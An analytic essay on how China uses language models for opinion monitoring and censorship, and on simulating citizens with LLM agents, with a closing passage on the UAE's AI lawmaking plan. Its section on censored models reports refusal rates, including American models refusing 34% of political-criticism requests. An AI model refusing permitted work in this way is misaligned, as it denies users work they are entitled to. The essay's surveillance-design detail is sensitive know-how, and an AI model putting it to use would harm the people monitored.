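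People then check the alerts. In 2019 the Beijing traffic police wanted at least three analysts to cover day and night, and expected to need 10 to 15 bulletins a day on sensitive posts. Buyers often want daily, weekly and monthly reports too. The driver's complaint may therefore reach the head of the traffic police as one line in a bulletin or a tiny part of a monthly chart.

One such report followed the February 2020 death of Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumors" about the new coronavirus. Within hours, a company called Warming High-Tech was drafting a special report for the central authorities. The report described the public's grief and indignation, and recommended giving more help to the affected regions, responding promptly to people's demands, praising Li's contribution and shutting down rumors.

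Demand grew after 2016, when the State Council made government bodies at every level responsible for responding to online criticism. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026) describes a crowded market with no dominant supplier, where state media such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily* own many of the firms. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Ong 2026) values the wider business of online surveillance and opinion management at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

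Most buyers want to know what people are saying specifically about them. About 40 Party and state offices in Beijing had each sought their own system, and offices rarely share data. The traffic police may learn a lot about parking fines, but nobody combines their findings with the tax office's. An office that hears of a scandal early can also try to contain it before its superiors find out. Some information does travel upwards, since a Xinhua subsidiary sells a channel through which local officials can report major incidents directly to the central authorities.

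Officials also spoil one another's data by posting comments under false names. Suppose 1,000 people post about a new parking fee and 300 of them object. If one office adds 500 supportive posts, the share of objections falls from 30% to 20%, and another office monitoring the posts may conclude that the fee is fairly popular. An office could easily post that many. In 2019 the Beijing High People's Court sought 10,000 Weibo accounts and 20,000 accounts on other sites, along with software that could publish 5,000 posts an hour.

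### What language models change

Platforms have generally filtered posts with lists of keywords, as ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* describes. A keyword search misses the complaint when a driver sarcastically thanks the police for their generosity. A language model can often recognise the sarcasm, and it can also identify what he is complaining about and summarise a thousand similar posts.

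A leaked dataset gives some idea of how developers use this ability. According to TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, it contains 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive content, including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who extort money from entrepreneurs. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) adds that the instructions divide content into 38 categories and that the dataset's exact origin is unknown. A government that wanted to learn about local problems would look for many of the same posts.

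Having a language model read a post is probably far cheaper than paying a person to read it. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers and found that the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. If a reviewer on that salary reads one post every ten seconds, ten million posts take about 13 years of full-time work and cost roughly 470,000 to 950,000 yuan. If a language model costs two yuan per million tokens (words or parts of words) and uses 300 tokens per post, including its instructions, the same posts cost 6,000 yuan.

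Total spending may not have fallen, however. In a Carnegie Endowment essay, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) says it is unclear whether AI has made China's public security much cheaper. Jennifer Pan, who worked on the study of posts deleted in 2011, gives one reason for doubt in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* She says the models that sort text also produce much more of it, and she doesn't know which effect is larger.

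Monitoring software now covers material that older software handled badly. In 2019 a district office in Beijing noted that audio and video were still hard to process. Baidu now sells a system that screens text, images, audio, video and live streams. But Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models perform poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because too few people speak them to make good models profitable. The state is therefore funding the work itself, partly through a laboratory at Minzu University of China that wants to build an opinion "prevention and control platform" in these languages. Until that work succeeds, the software will remain weakest in these languages, some of which are spoken by groups that Beijing trusts least.

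The evidence on speed comes mainly from vendors. Eefung, a firm in Changsha, advertises a tool that it says makes writing opinion reports more than ten times as efficient. According to Ohlberg, GoLaxy, a company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others claim that DeepSeek's models have made their monitoring more effective. Neither claim is backed by a published test.

OpenAI has seen some of this work because people asked ChatGPT for help with it. *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes how OpenAI banned accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to correct code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored foreign social media. The model most often listed in the code as the tool's engine was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the American company Meta that anyone can download. According to the pitches, the tool's findings went to Chinese embassies and intelligence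 agents, but OpenAI could not verify this.

The users described in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) were doing something closer to ordinary domestic monitoring. They used vocabulary typical of China's public security system and asked ChatGPT to assess the risk that protests, petitions, school bullying or traffic enforcement would provoke public anger. They also asked it to design a system to collect "harmful" posts from "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data.

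These cases show that people doing such work want language models, but they are a poor guide to how many offices use them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the accounts the company found as individual users, not as large-scale adoption by institutions. An office with a good Chinese model would also have little reason to use an American chatbot whose operator can see the requests.

People still do much of the work. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) describes an enormous amount of manual labour in Chinese information control. In the job advertisements, employers ask for reviewers with "political acumen" and a sense of which news will become sensitive. They also expect reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers can improve it, which may help the software replace some of those reviewers.

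### How a commercial censorship system performs

In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. They compared its decisions with those of human-led censorship on several real datasets. They also tested how well it worked when people disguised keywords, and whether it treated collective action differently from other political threats.

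They found that the system's decisions differed notably from the human ones. Part of that difference may come from disagreement among the human censors, since software can't match two conflicting decisions about the same post. The 2014 experiment by King and his co-authors found that Chinese websites varied widely in what they held back.

Cao and his co-authors conclude that the system's main strength is profiling users and sorting information at scale, which complements other methods of control. This makes it more useful for learning about public opinion than its record as a censor suggests. A mayor who wants to know what residents are complaining about needs software that can tell complaints about housing from complaints about hospitals, whether or not it would delete the same posts as a human censor.

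Profiling users is mainly useful to the police, and it may make the sorting of posts less informative. According to Ryan and colleagues, Tencent's moderation system gives users risk scores and penalizes repeated violations more heavily. A user who knows this has a reason to avoid political subjects altogether. The system might then sort the remaining posts very accurately while the mayor learns less from them.

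### Yang's experiment on Weibo posts

Censorship and self-censorship strip training data of the information AI needs to recognise dissent, which the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the authoritarian data problem. In a survey of 523 Chinese social media users for *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% admitted to at least some self-censorship. Respondents were more careful when reposting than when commenting.

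The idea grew out of earlier work by Yang and Roberts (2021). In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, they trained one version of a program on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The program turned words into lists of numbers, much as hotline software does with complaints, and the two versions associated very different adjectives with subjects such as democracy, freedom and collective action. An opinion monitor built on the censored version may therefore rate a post differently from one built on the Wikipedia version, even if no one intended to bias it.

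Yang then asked whether repression makes AI worse at censorship itself. According to Farrell's detailed account of the experiment, Yang began with 10 million Weibo posts and scored them for political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, which he did not name. This let him approximate the software Chinese censors use and see how its accuracy changed with its training data.

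In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the software's accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell further during political crises. In an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang explains that people reveal their true preferences during crises. The data then include opinions and phrases that people had previously kept to themselves.

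Adding more posts from inside China barely helped. If people are too frightened to use a certain phrase about the national leader, even a million posts will contain no examples of it, so the software can't learn the phrase from a larger collection. The extra posts may even make the developers overconfident, because the software will do better on the ordinary posts they use to test it.

Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-speaking users of Twitter, which China blocks, improved the software's accuracy significantly. These users could write things that people on Weibo would not, so the software learned to recognise such statements. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang, 2023) argues that this gives autocracies an advantage, because they can collect useful data from democracies, while democracies take in data that repression has distorted.

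Chinese agencies have the means to do this. Stars and Stripes' *China harvests masses of data on Western targets* (2022), which carries a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that they had already used their domestic monitoring software on Facebook and Twitter to gather information about foreign targets. But foreign posts are an imperfect substitute for domestic ones, because an emigrant in Toronto doesn't write like a factory worker in Henan who is trying to get past a filter. Law is more pessimistic than Farrell about using foreign data and says that, in academic simulations, it did not make up for the bias in domestic data.

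Yang's experiment measures how well software recognises sensitive posts, which is only part of what a government needs to learn what the public thinks. The result matters for monitoring because software can't include a complaint in a report if it can't recognise it. In a crisis, though, officials could ask people to read a sample of the new posts. This would take longer, but the honest opinions would be there to read. In calm periods, people may never write those opinions down, in which case human readers would not help.

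### Do newer models escape the problem?

Yang's result with foreign posts suggests that newer models should do better. Large language models learn from text written all over the world, including a great deal of uncensored Chinese. A company that builds a monitor on Llama gets much of the benefit of this text without collecting any Twitter posts. Its engineers can also have a model write thousands of invented complaints to use as training examples.

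Chinese models are themselves censored, which might reduce this advantage, since a model that refuses to read posts about protests is of little use for monitoring them. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 evades politically sensitive questions in more than one language, and models trained on its output do the same. Margaret Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek had refused to answer, or had made mistakes, when she used it to analyse Chinese legal documents.

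This is probably fixable. A model that won't discuss a subject can often still learn to label it, and the leaked dataset seems to contain instructions for doing that. A company could also use a foreign model, as the people who wrote the code OpenAI saw apparently planned to do.

State propaganda in a model's training data can introduce a subtler bias. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers trained a model on 64,000 additional examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model's answers described China as an autocracy, while the retrained model's described it as democratic. The researchers also put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. For Claude Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. These tests show how models answer questions, and a model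 that answers badly might still recognise an angry post. But if it has learned to treat official phrases as neutral, it may miss people who use them sarcastically.

Newer models will also misread new coded language for a while. Law gives the example of the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022, which had no text for software to analyze. A current model can probably interpret such a symbol once a few people have explained it online, so the delay may be much shorter than for the models Yang tested.

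Better software for reading posts cannot detect opinions that people never post. Suppose 100 people are angry about a new fee. Ten say so plainly online, 20 use jokes and code words, and 70 say nothing. A keyword system might count 10 angry people. Software that understood every post would count 30, but it would still miss the 70 who said nothing.

Yang's finding about recognition therefore probably applies much less to newer models, but the silence remains. His doctoral dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, extended the experiments to open-source language models and concluded that authoritarian politics both helps and limits the use of AI for repression. The Weibo test is worth repeating with a current model, particularly on posts from a crisis that began after the model's training ended.

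### Ten threats among a million people

Even when software reads public opinion well, rulers must choose how much evidence it needs before it flags someone. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that this creates an unavoidable trade-off. Flagging people on weaker evidence catches more real opponents, but it also catches more innocent people, who may come to resent the government.

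The problem is worst when real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If this means that it correctly flags 99% of the threats and ignores 99% of everyone else, it will catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in every 1,000 people flagged is a real threat.

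The government can shorten the list by demanding stronger evidence. The first row of the table is this example. The other two rows use invented error rates to show what might happen as the evidence threshold rises.

| Evidence needed for an alarm | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Threats caught | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Moderate | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 2 |
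| Strong | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 5 |

The highest threshold shrinks the list to about 105 people, but the list omits half of the threats and still includes 100 innocent people.

This arithmetic depends on the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change it. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would produce about one false alarm. Their better argument is that governments are unlikely ever to get one that accurate. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, so last year's data becomes a poor guide. Officials also hide incidents when their superiors want calm and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance, and suppliers overstate how well their products work.

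False alarms also do less harm if someone checks them before acting. At five minutes each, checking 10,000 people would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months for one person. A national government can easily spare the staff for that, although screening a billion people at the same error rate would require a thousand times as much checking.

The damage is much greater if the police question all 10,000. Nearly all of them would have done nothing, and their friends would hear about it. Some governments may not mind, since frightening innocent people also discourages opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people obey partly because they believe the software detects more than it does. But those people also hide their opinions, so the government has worse data the next time it trains the software.

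Their argument applies mainly to finding unknown individuals in a whole population. They accept that AI works well when police already have a suspect and only need to identify him, or when it sorts leads for people to review. Ong focuses on how companies manage discussions and concludes, more gloomily, that surveillance is becoming more precise and better at stopping trouble in advance. Both may be right, because a company that spots 5,000 angry posts about a bank can slow their spread without knowing which writers might organise a protest.

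Because threats are rare, it also matters how a contract defines "accuracy". In the example, a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate. The propaganda department in Shijingshan, a district of Beijing, required its supplier's early warnings to be at least 80% accurate. This is a demanding standard if it means that four out of five alarms must be real, but if it means that the software must classify 80% of posts correctly, a system that never raised an alarm could meet it.

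### Estimating discontent without identifying anyone

A government can gauge whether people accept a policy more easily than it can find ten conspirators. To gauge acceptance, it only needs to know roughly what share of people are unhappy, so it can tolerate many mistakes about individuals if it knows how often the software makes them. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

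Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of discontented people whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. The correction is

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 residents dislike a new parking fee. The software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 240 of the 300 who dislike the fee, and wrongly flags 70 of the other 700. The flagged share is therefore 31%, and the correction gives

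(0.31 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%

The estimate is exactly right, even though the software misjudged 130 people. A real sample would add random error, which the correction would make somewhat larger. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, the formula's denominator would be 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would become an error of ten points in the estimate. Poor software can therefore still be useful, as long as it is clearly better than tossing a coin.

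The correction fails when analysts are looking for ten threats among a million people. Suppose they believe the specificity is 99% when it is really 98.9%. The software would flag about 11,010 people, and the formula would put the number of threats at about 1,030. An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters when 30% of people are discontented, but it can be much larger than the true figure when almost nobody is.

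A bigger danger is that the error rates change while the government goes on using the old ones. Suppose that a crisis raises the share of residents who dislike the city's policy from 30% to 50%. At the same time, the police make some arrests, and people turn to code words or stop posting. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, while specificity stays at 90%. The software now flags 250 of the 500 discontented residents and 50 of the others, or 30% of the total. With the old error rates, the correction gives

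(0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 29%

The mayor reads that discontent has fallen from 30% to 29%, when it has actually risen to 50%. The same formula would give the correct figure with the new sensitivity.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose that discontent stays at 30%, but a fire at a chemical plant has everyone writing about smoke and danger. The software mistakes some of this worry for criticism of the government, and its specificity falls to 70%. It flags 240 of the discontented residents and 210 of the others, or 45% in total, and correcting this figure with the old rates gives an estimate of 50%. The mayor might then call out the police even though discontent has not risen.

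The government can detect some of these changes by having people read a random sample of posts each week and comparing their judgements with the software's. This would catch new slang and the confusion over the fire, but it would miss residents who have stopped posting and would not show whether someone who praises the fee online privately dislikes it.

To measure sensitivity against what people privately believe, officials need a source that fear affects less, such as an anonymous survey. A small one could be enough, and the software could then track changes between surveys and show which districts were getting angrier. But the software's error rates, estimated from a survey in a calm month, would be out of date soon after a crackdown. Officials would have to run another survey during the crisis, when people have the most reason to doubt that it is anonymous.

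## Testing policies on simulated citizens

A government could question a simulated population instead of surveying frightened people. A simulated population is a set of language-model agents given personal profiles and used to predict how real people would respond. Officials could describe a new fee to 10,000 such agents in an afternoon without the public learning that the government was considering it.

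Simulated populations predict some ordinary behaviour fairly well, such as how households divide their spending. There is much less reason to trust them on opinions that people in China are afraid to express, because the models learn from text and surveys that fear and censorship have shaped.

### How a simulated population works

To simulate how residents would react to a parking fee, a city first needs profiles for the simulated residents, or agents. It can base them on a survey, giving each agent one respondent's age, job, income and earlier answers. It can also base them on social media. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built 1,000 agents modelled on users of X and Weibo, with software that infers each user's likely occupation, interests, posting style and habits of interaction from posts and account data.

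The mix of agents then has to match the city's population. If 30% of residents are over 60 but only 10% of agents are, each older agent gets a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of about 0.78.

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the software also stores what each agent has read and done, and adds some of it to the next prompt. In PolicySim, the chance that an agent recalls a particular memory is proportional to

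similarity × *e*^(−*λt*)

Here similarity measures how closely the memory matches the post the agent is reading, *t* is the number of rounds since the memory formed, and *λ* sets how fast agents forget. Suppose *λ* is 0.1. A ten-round-old memory of a parking fine, with a similarity of 0.9, gets a weight of 0.33. News about bus fares from the previous round, with a similarity of 0.5, gets 0.45, so the agent is more likely to recall the news. Whoever chooses *λ* therefore partly decides how long a grievance keeps affecting the agents.

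The operators then announce the fee. The agents may fill in a questionnaire, or they may post, reply and follow one another for several rounds while the software scores their views. PolicySim scores each agent as −1, 0 or 1 and averages the new score with the old one to reduce the effect of the model's mistakes. If the old score gets 80% of the weight, an agent who switches from firm support to firm opposition still has a slightly positive score three rounds later. This steadies the charts but delays any sign of a sudden shift in opinion, which is what a ruler most needs to see.

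The last and hardest step is to compare the results with what real people said or did. Most published work does only a little of this.

### What the main Chinese simulators have shown

Three Chinese university groups published large simulators in 2025. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Tsinghua University, *SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) one from Fudan University, and *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) one from Renmin University.

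| | AgentSociety | SocioVerse | YuLan-OneSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reported run | 10,000 agents | 331,836 agents | About 100,000 agents |
| Source of profiles | Mostly demographic data | Pool of 10 million social media users | Set for each scenario |
| Real data used as a check | Travel in a hurricane, effects of cash payments | American election, Chinese household spending | Brazilian housing prices |

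Simulations with many agents can involve little communication between them and cost little to run. AgentSociety's 10,000 agents had about 5 million interactions in a simulated day, but some 95% of these were requests for information about the simulated city, such as its roads and buildings. The average agent sent nine messages. A speed test with 10,000 agents made about 54,000 calls to a DeepSeek model, averaging just over 500 tokens each. At two yuan per million tokens, that costs about 55 yuan.

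AgentSociety's best check compared its agents' travel with real travel during Hurricane Dorian, which reached the southeastern United States in 2019. Piao and colleagues gave 1,000 agents the profiles of residents of Columbia, South Carolina, and fed them weather updates. Before the storm, between 70% and 90% of the agents travelled each day. That fell to about 30% when the storm arrived and then recovered. Real travel followed a similar path, although the size and speed of the changes differed somewhat at the peak.

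The other checks were easier to pass. When agents modelled on Texans received $1,000 a month, they spent more and became less depressed, as people did in a real trial. The comparison covers only the direction of the effects, which most people could have guessed. In an experiment on gun control, 89% of agents became more moderate after hearing only from the other side. Piao and colleagues give no comparable figure for real people, and 89% seems high for a subject on which Americans are so entrenched.

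An experiment set in Beijing most closely resembles a Chinese pilot programme. Six research teams each tried to persuade the same 200 simulated residents to drive less, using conversations, posters and citywide announcements. All six campaigns cut the agents' emissions, and appeals to personal conscience generally worked better than telling agents what others expected of them. Nobody tried the campaigns on real residents. Companies train language models to be cooperative, so the agents may be easier to persuade than real people.

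SocioVerse bases its simulated citizens on a pool of real people, made up of about 9.2 million users of Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle app also known as Xiaohongshu, and a million users of X. Software inferred up to 15 attributes for each user, including income, religion, ideology and personality. The pool contains an average of about 4.5 posts per Rednote user, which is little evidence for inferring someone's ideology, especially if the posts are about restaurants or skincare.

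In SocioVerse's test on an American presidential election, the two best models predicted the winner in 92% of states. But only five states changed party between 2016 and 2020, and six between 2020 and 2024, so repeating each state's previous result would have been right about 90% of the time. The agents' profiles also included their party and ideology, which make an American's vote fairly easy to guess. In battleground states, the same two models were right 80% and 87% of the time.

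Most of that accuracy came from having the right mix of voters. For one model, GPT-4o-mini, the typical error in battleground vote shares was 3.9 percentage points. Removing the users' past posts raised the error to 5.2 points, and randomizing the agents' demographics as well raised it to 32. China has no contested national elections, so it has no equivalent record of how each group votes.

SocioVerse's test of reactions to news was set in China but had no answers from real people for comparison. Zhang and colleagues asked 20,000 agents about the release of ChatGPT and compared their answers with those of other agents, modelled on Rednote users who had discussed the release. Agreement between the two groups shows that the software is consistent, but it is weak evidence of what the users thought.

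The test on household spending was better. Zhang and colleagues gave 16,000 agents incomes based on regional averages, asked them how much they spent in eight categories and compared the answers with official statistics. The two matched closely overall, but every model did worst on housing, where the error was at least seven times as large as for daily necessities. People have little reason to lie about what they spend on food, so this result doesn't show that the method would work for political opinions.

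YuLan-OneSim writes the code for a simulation from a researcher's description in ordinary language. It comes with 50 ready-made scenarios, including opinion polling, policy implementation and rebellion. Wang and colleagues tested it in two ways, neither of which involved public opinion. They first reproduced a well-known theory from 1997 about how neighbours grow culturally alike while separate groups persist. The theory was probably in the language model's training data, which makes this a weak test. They also reproduced the general shape of Brazilian housing prices, but the simulation had too few homes in the middle of the range.

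Users of YuLan-OneSim can also mark unrealistic responses and supply better ones, and the system retrains its model on the corrections. This could make the simulation more realistic if the corrections were based on evidence. But a propaganda official who found the simulated citizens implausibly angry could correct their responses until they were calm, and the results would then match what the official already believed.

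### Making mistakes before the decision

In *Trial and error reduction*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, the Tsinghua computer scientists Zhou and Liu (2026) make the case for simulating policies. They argue that ageing populations and slow growth leave governments less money to recover from bad policies, and that simulation lets governments do some of the learning before they decide, while a policy is still easy to change. For example, before imposing a new tax, a finance ministry could estimate how different income groups would respond and which regions would bear most of the cost.

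A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to help a government choose which policies to pilot. Suppose a city has ten designs for a parking fee, residents would accept three of them, and the city can pilot only a couple. If the simulator passes 80% of the acceptable designs and 30% of the unacceptable ones, it will on average pass 2.4 acceptable designs and 2.1 unacceptable ones. Just over half of the designs that pass would then be acceptable, compared with three in ten at the start. The city would still need a pilot to find out which of those designs residents would accept.

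Simulation could also cover the places that real pilots tend to leave out, such as poor counties and cities with a history of protest, but it may be least accurate there. In SocioVerse's spending test, every model was more accurate in the ten regions with the largest economies than in the country as a whole.

Zhou and Liu's only Chinese example is Hangzhou's City Brain, which simulates traffic before changing the signals. They credit it with raising average speeds by around 15%. Computers do this kind of task well, but the movement of cars is easier to observe than drivers' opinions of officials. Zhou and Liu also warn that errors in complex models can go unnoticed until they do harm. They cite the algorithm used by the British exam regulator in 2020, which marked down strong students because their schools had done badly in the past.

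The simulators' designers propose more ambitious uses. Piao and colleagues suggest using them to compare policies such as carbon taxes and welfare reforms, and to anticipate "emergent public opinion crises". *Large-Scale Social Simulators*, a 2026 Chinese article that uses AgentSociety as its main example, proposes assessing policies and rehearsing public opinion in advance. Zhang and colleagues mention predicting the effects of policy changes and social movements.

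There is very little evidence that any Chinese government body tests policies on simulated citizens. These works discuss official use as a possibility, and *Large-Scale Social Simulators* writes of "potential" value. A propaganda department might well use such a system without announcing it. But researchers have found thousands of procurement notices for opinion monitoring, and nothing similar has come to light for simulated populations.

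### How well models reproduce Chinese survey answers

Models can predict the public's average answer correctly and still be badly wrong about public opinion. In this invented example, both groups answer a question about the parking fee.

| Answer | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very unhappy | 30% | 0% |
| 2. Unhappy | 10% | 10% |
| 3. Neutral | 20% | 80% |
| 4. Happy | 10% | 10% |
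| 5. Very happy | 30% | 0% |

The average is 3 in both columns, but the simulation misses the 30% of residents who are very unhappy. Researchers therefore often use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps the answers in one column would have to move to match the other. Here 60% of the simulated answers have to move two steps, so the distance is 1.2.

The example is exaggerated, but language models do tend to choose the middle option too often when answering surveys. In *Simulating Social Perceptions with LLMs*, Jiang and Lin summarise two studies that tried to correct this and other errors. One concerned "common prosperity", the Chinese government's campaign to narrow the gap between rich and poor. Answers from GPT-5 without special training were 1.44 away from the real distribution, compared with 0.30 to 0.46 for models trained on interviews and questionnaires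 about the subject.

Models that haven't been trained on survey data are better at imitating educated people who are active online, because those people write more of the text the models learn from. Training on survey data helped most with the groups the models had represented badly, including rural residents, people over 75, and people with low incomes, little education or informal jobs. A government that used an ordinary chatbot to gauge reaction to a pension cut would therefore get its worst predictions for many of the people who depend on the pension.

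The remedy relies on human surveys, which simulation was meant to replace. The second study used more than 400,000 survey records and 44,000 interview dialogues from several countries, plus 1,679 new questionnaires and 161 new interviews. Jiang and Lin conclude that models should assist human surveys, for example by testing questions in advance, rather than replace them.

Emotions may be harder to simulate than opinions. In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models how people would feel when an office gave them pointless paperwork or delays. They compared the answers with earlier experiments in which software read the facial expressions of 120 to 150 people in each of Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China.

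In Germany the strongest emotions were anger, frustration and confusion, and GPT-5 named all three. In mainland China they were fear, surprise and anger. With cultural information in its prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.2 there, the score for getting one of the three emotions right. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without cultural information (0.42) than with it (0.10). None of the models put fear among its top three.

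The finding is tentative because it comes from a single scenario set in a university, and software that reads faces can misjudge them. If it holds up, it is a serious problem for anyone simulating life under an authoritarian government, because the models missed fear even in a dispute over paperwork, where nobody was criticising the state.

### Censored models and frightened respondents

A Chinese government office would probably run its simulation on a Chinese model. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that China censors.

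When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

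Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models refused more often simply because they were trained on Chinese text, from which censors have removed much of the discussion of collective action. If so, the language of the question should matter more than the country the model came from. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. That gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not just worse in general. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a public chatbot. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before those rules took effect. Pan and Xu think the rules are an important cause, but caution that this kind of comparison can't prove it.

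Pan and Xu asked models for facts rather than having them play citizens, but refusals could also distort a simulation. Suppose 400 of 1,000 agents should object to a land seizure, and the model refuses to play half of those 400 because their answers would mention a protest. If the operators discard the refusals, 200 of the remaining 800 agents object, and the office sees 25% opposition instead of 40%.

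An office could avoid many refusals by using a model without the usual restrictions, as developers of monitoring software have done. Switching to an American chatbot would only partly solve the problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, nearly all American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of those concerning five freer countries. Two models refused none, so refusals depend heavily on the choice of model. Some American models also tend to answer more favourably about China's leaders in Chinese, which would matter because a simulation of Chinese citizens would normally run in that language.

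A completely uncensored model would still have to learn from what people are willing to say. Suppose 900 of 1,000 residents say in a survey that they trust the city government, but 300 of them are lying. The more closely engineers train a model to match the survey, the more accurately it reproduces those 300 false answers. A model that matches perfectly predicts 90% trust, and checking it against the survey appears to confirm the prediction, but the true figure is 60%.

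Telling the agents to answer honestly doesn't solve this, because a language model has no private opinion to reveal. The instruction makes it predict what such a person might secretly think, based on whatever candid text was in its training data, much of it by people who live abroad or feel safe enough to write. The prediction may be good, but the office can't use the survey to confirm it, because it no longer trusts the survey.

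Researchers can sometimes measure hidden opinions with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "I trust the city government". If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of people trust the government, and nobody has had to admit that they don't. Engineers could adjust a simulation to match that figure. But the method needs large samples of real people and gives only totals for groups, so it can't supply the honest individual answers to build agents from.

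A protest would be hard to predict even with a well-adjusted simulation. In the earlier example of ten citizens, the whole protest depended on B becoming slightly more willing to join. No simulator described here has been shown to detect a change that small, let alone identify which citizen changed.

### Rehearsing a scandal

One of AgentSociety's experiments deals with public anger in China. In January 2022, a video showed a woman chained by the neck in a shed in Feng County, in the city of Xuzhou. The county at first denied that she had been trafficked. After weeks of outrage online, the authorities punished local officials and acknowledged that traffickers had sold her.

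Piao and colleagues used this case to study how "inflammatory" messages spread among several hundred agents. Emotional and one-sided messages about the woman spread further than neutral ones. When the researchers tried to stop the inflammatory messages, suspending accounts that repeatedly shared them worked better than cutting the connections that carried them. In interviews, the agents said they shared the messages out of sympathy and worry, because they felt others should know, and because they wanted institutions to respond.

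In the real case, public anger helped expose a crime that the county had denied. If Xuzhou had suspended the angriest accounts in the first week, Beijing might have learned much less about its officials there. The experiment tested only ways of suppressing the messages. The same simulator could have tested which official statement would satisfy people, or whether a prompt investigation would calm them. Either test would have been closer to learning from the public.

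A good model of how people react can help a government avoid an unpopular policy, but it can also show the government how to impose the policy with the least resistance. This is the main objection to making simulations more accurate. The danger is greater because the results are hard to check, so an official can present a weak simulation as scientific proof that the public agrees.

Some researchers who see promise in these tools therefore want conditions on their use. They argue that nobody should treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result, that the people simulated should participate, and that someone should be accountable for each simulation. They also want developers and users to report publicly how they built and used each system. China's government would find the conditions on participation and accountability especially hard to meet. A Uyghur farmer can't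 safely dispute the answers police get from a simulated Uyghur farmer, and a ruler who wants to test public opinion in secret would find simulations much less appealing if the people simulated had to take part.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan for AI and the law

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced the most ambitious official plan of this kind, though it concerns laws more than simulated people. Hereditary rulers govern the seven emirates, political parties are banned, and the partly elected Federal National Council is mainly advisory. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI in every stage of lawmaking. *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws* (Al Khawaldeh, 2025) quotes the announcement's promise to "track the daily impact of laws on our people and economy". The government expected to speed up legislation by up to 70%.

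A UAE government white paper presented at Davos in January 2026 centres on a "unified regulatory digital twin", a live, machine-readable copy of the country's laws, regulations and court rulings. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*, the cabinet's general secretariat wrote the paper with the consulting firm PwC and Presight, an Abu Dhabi data company.

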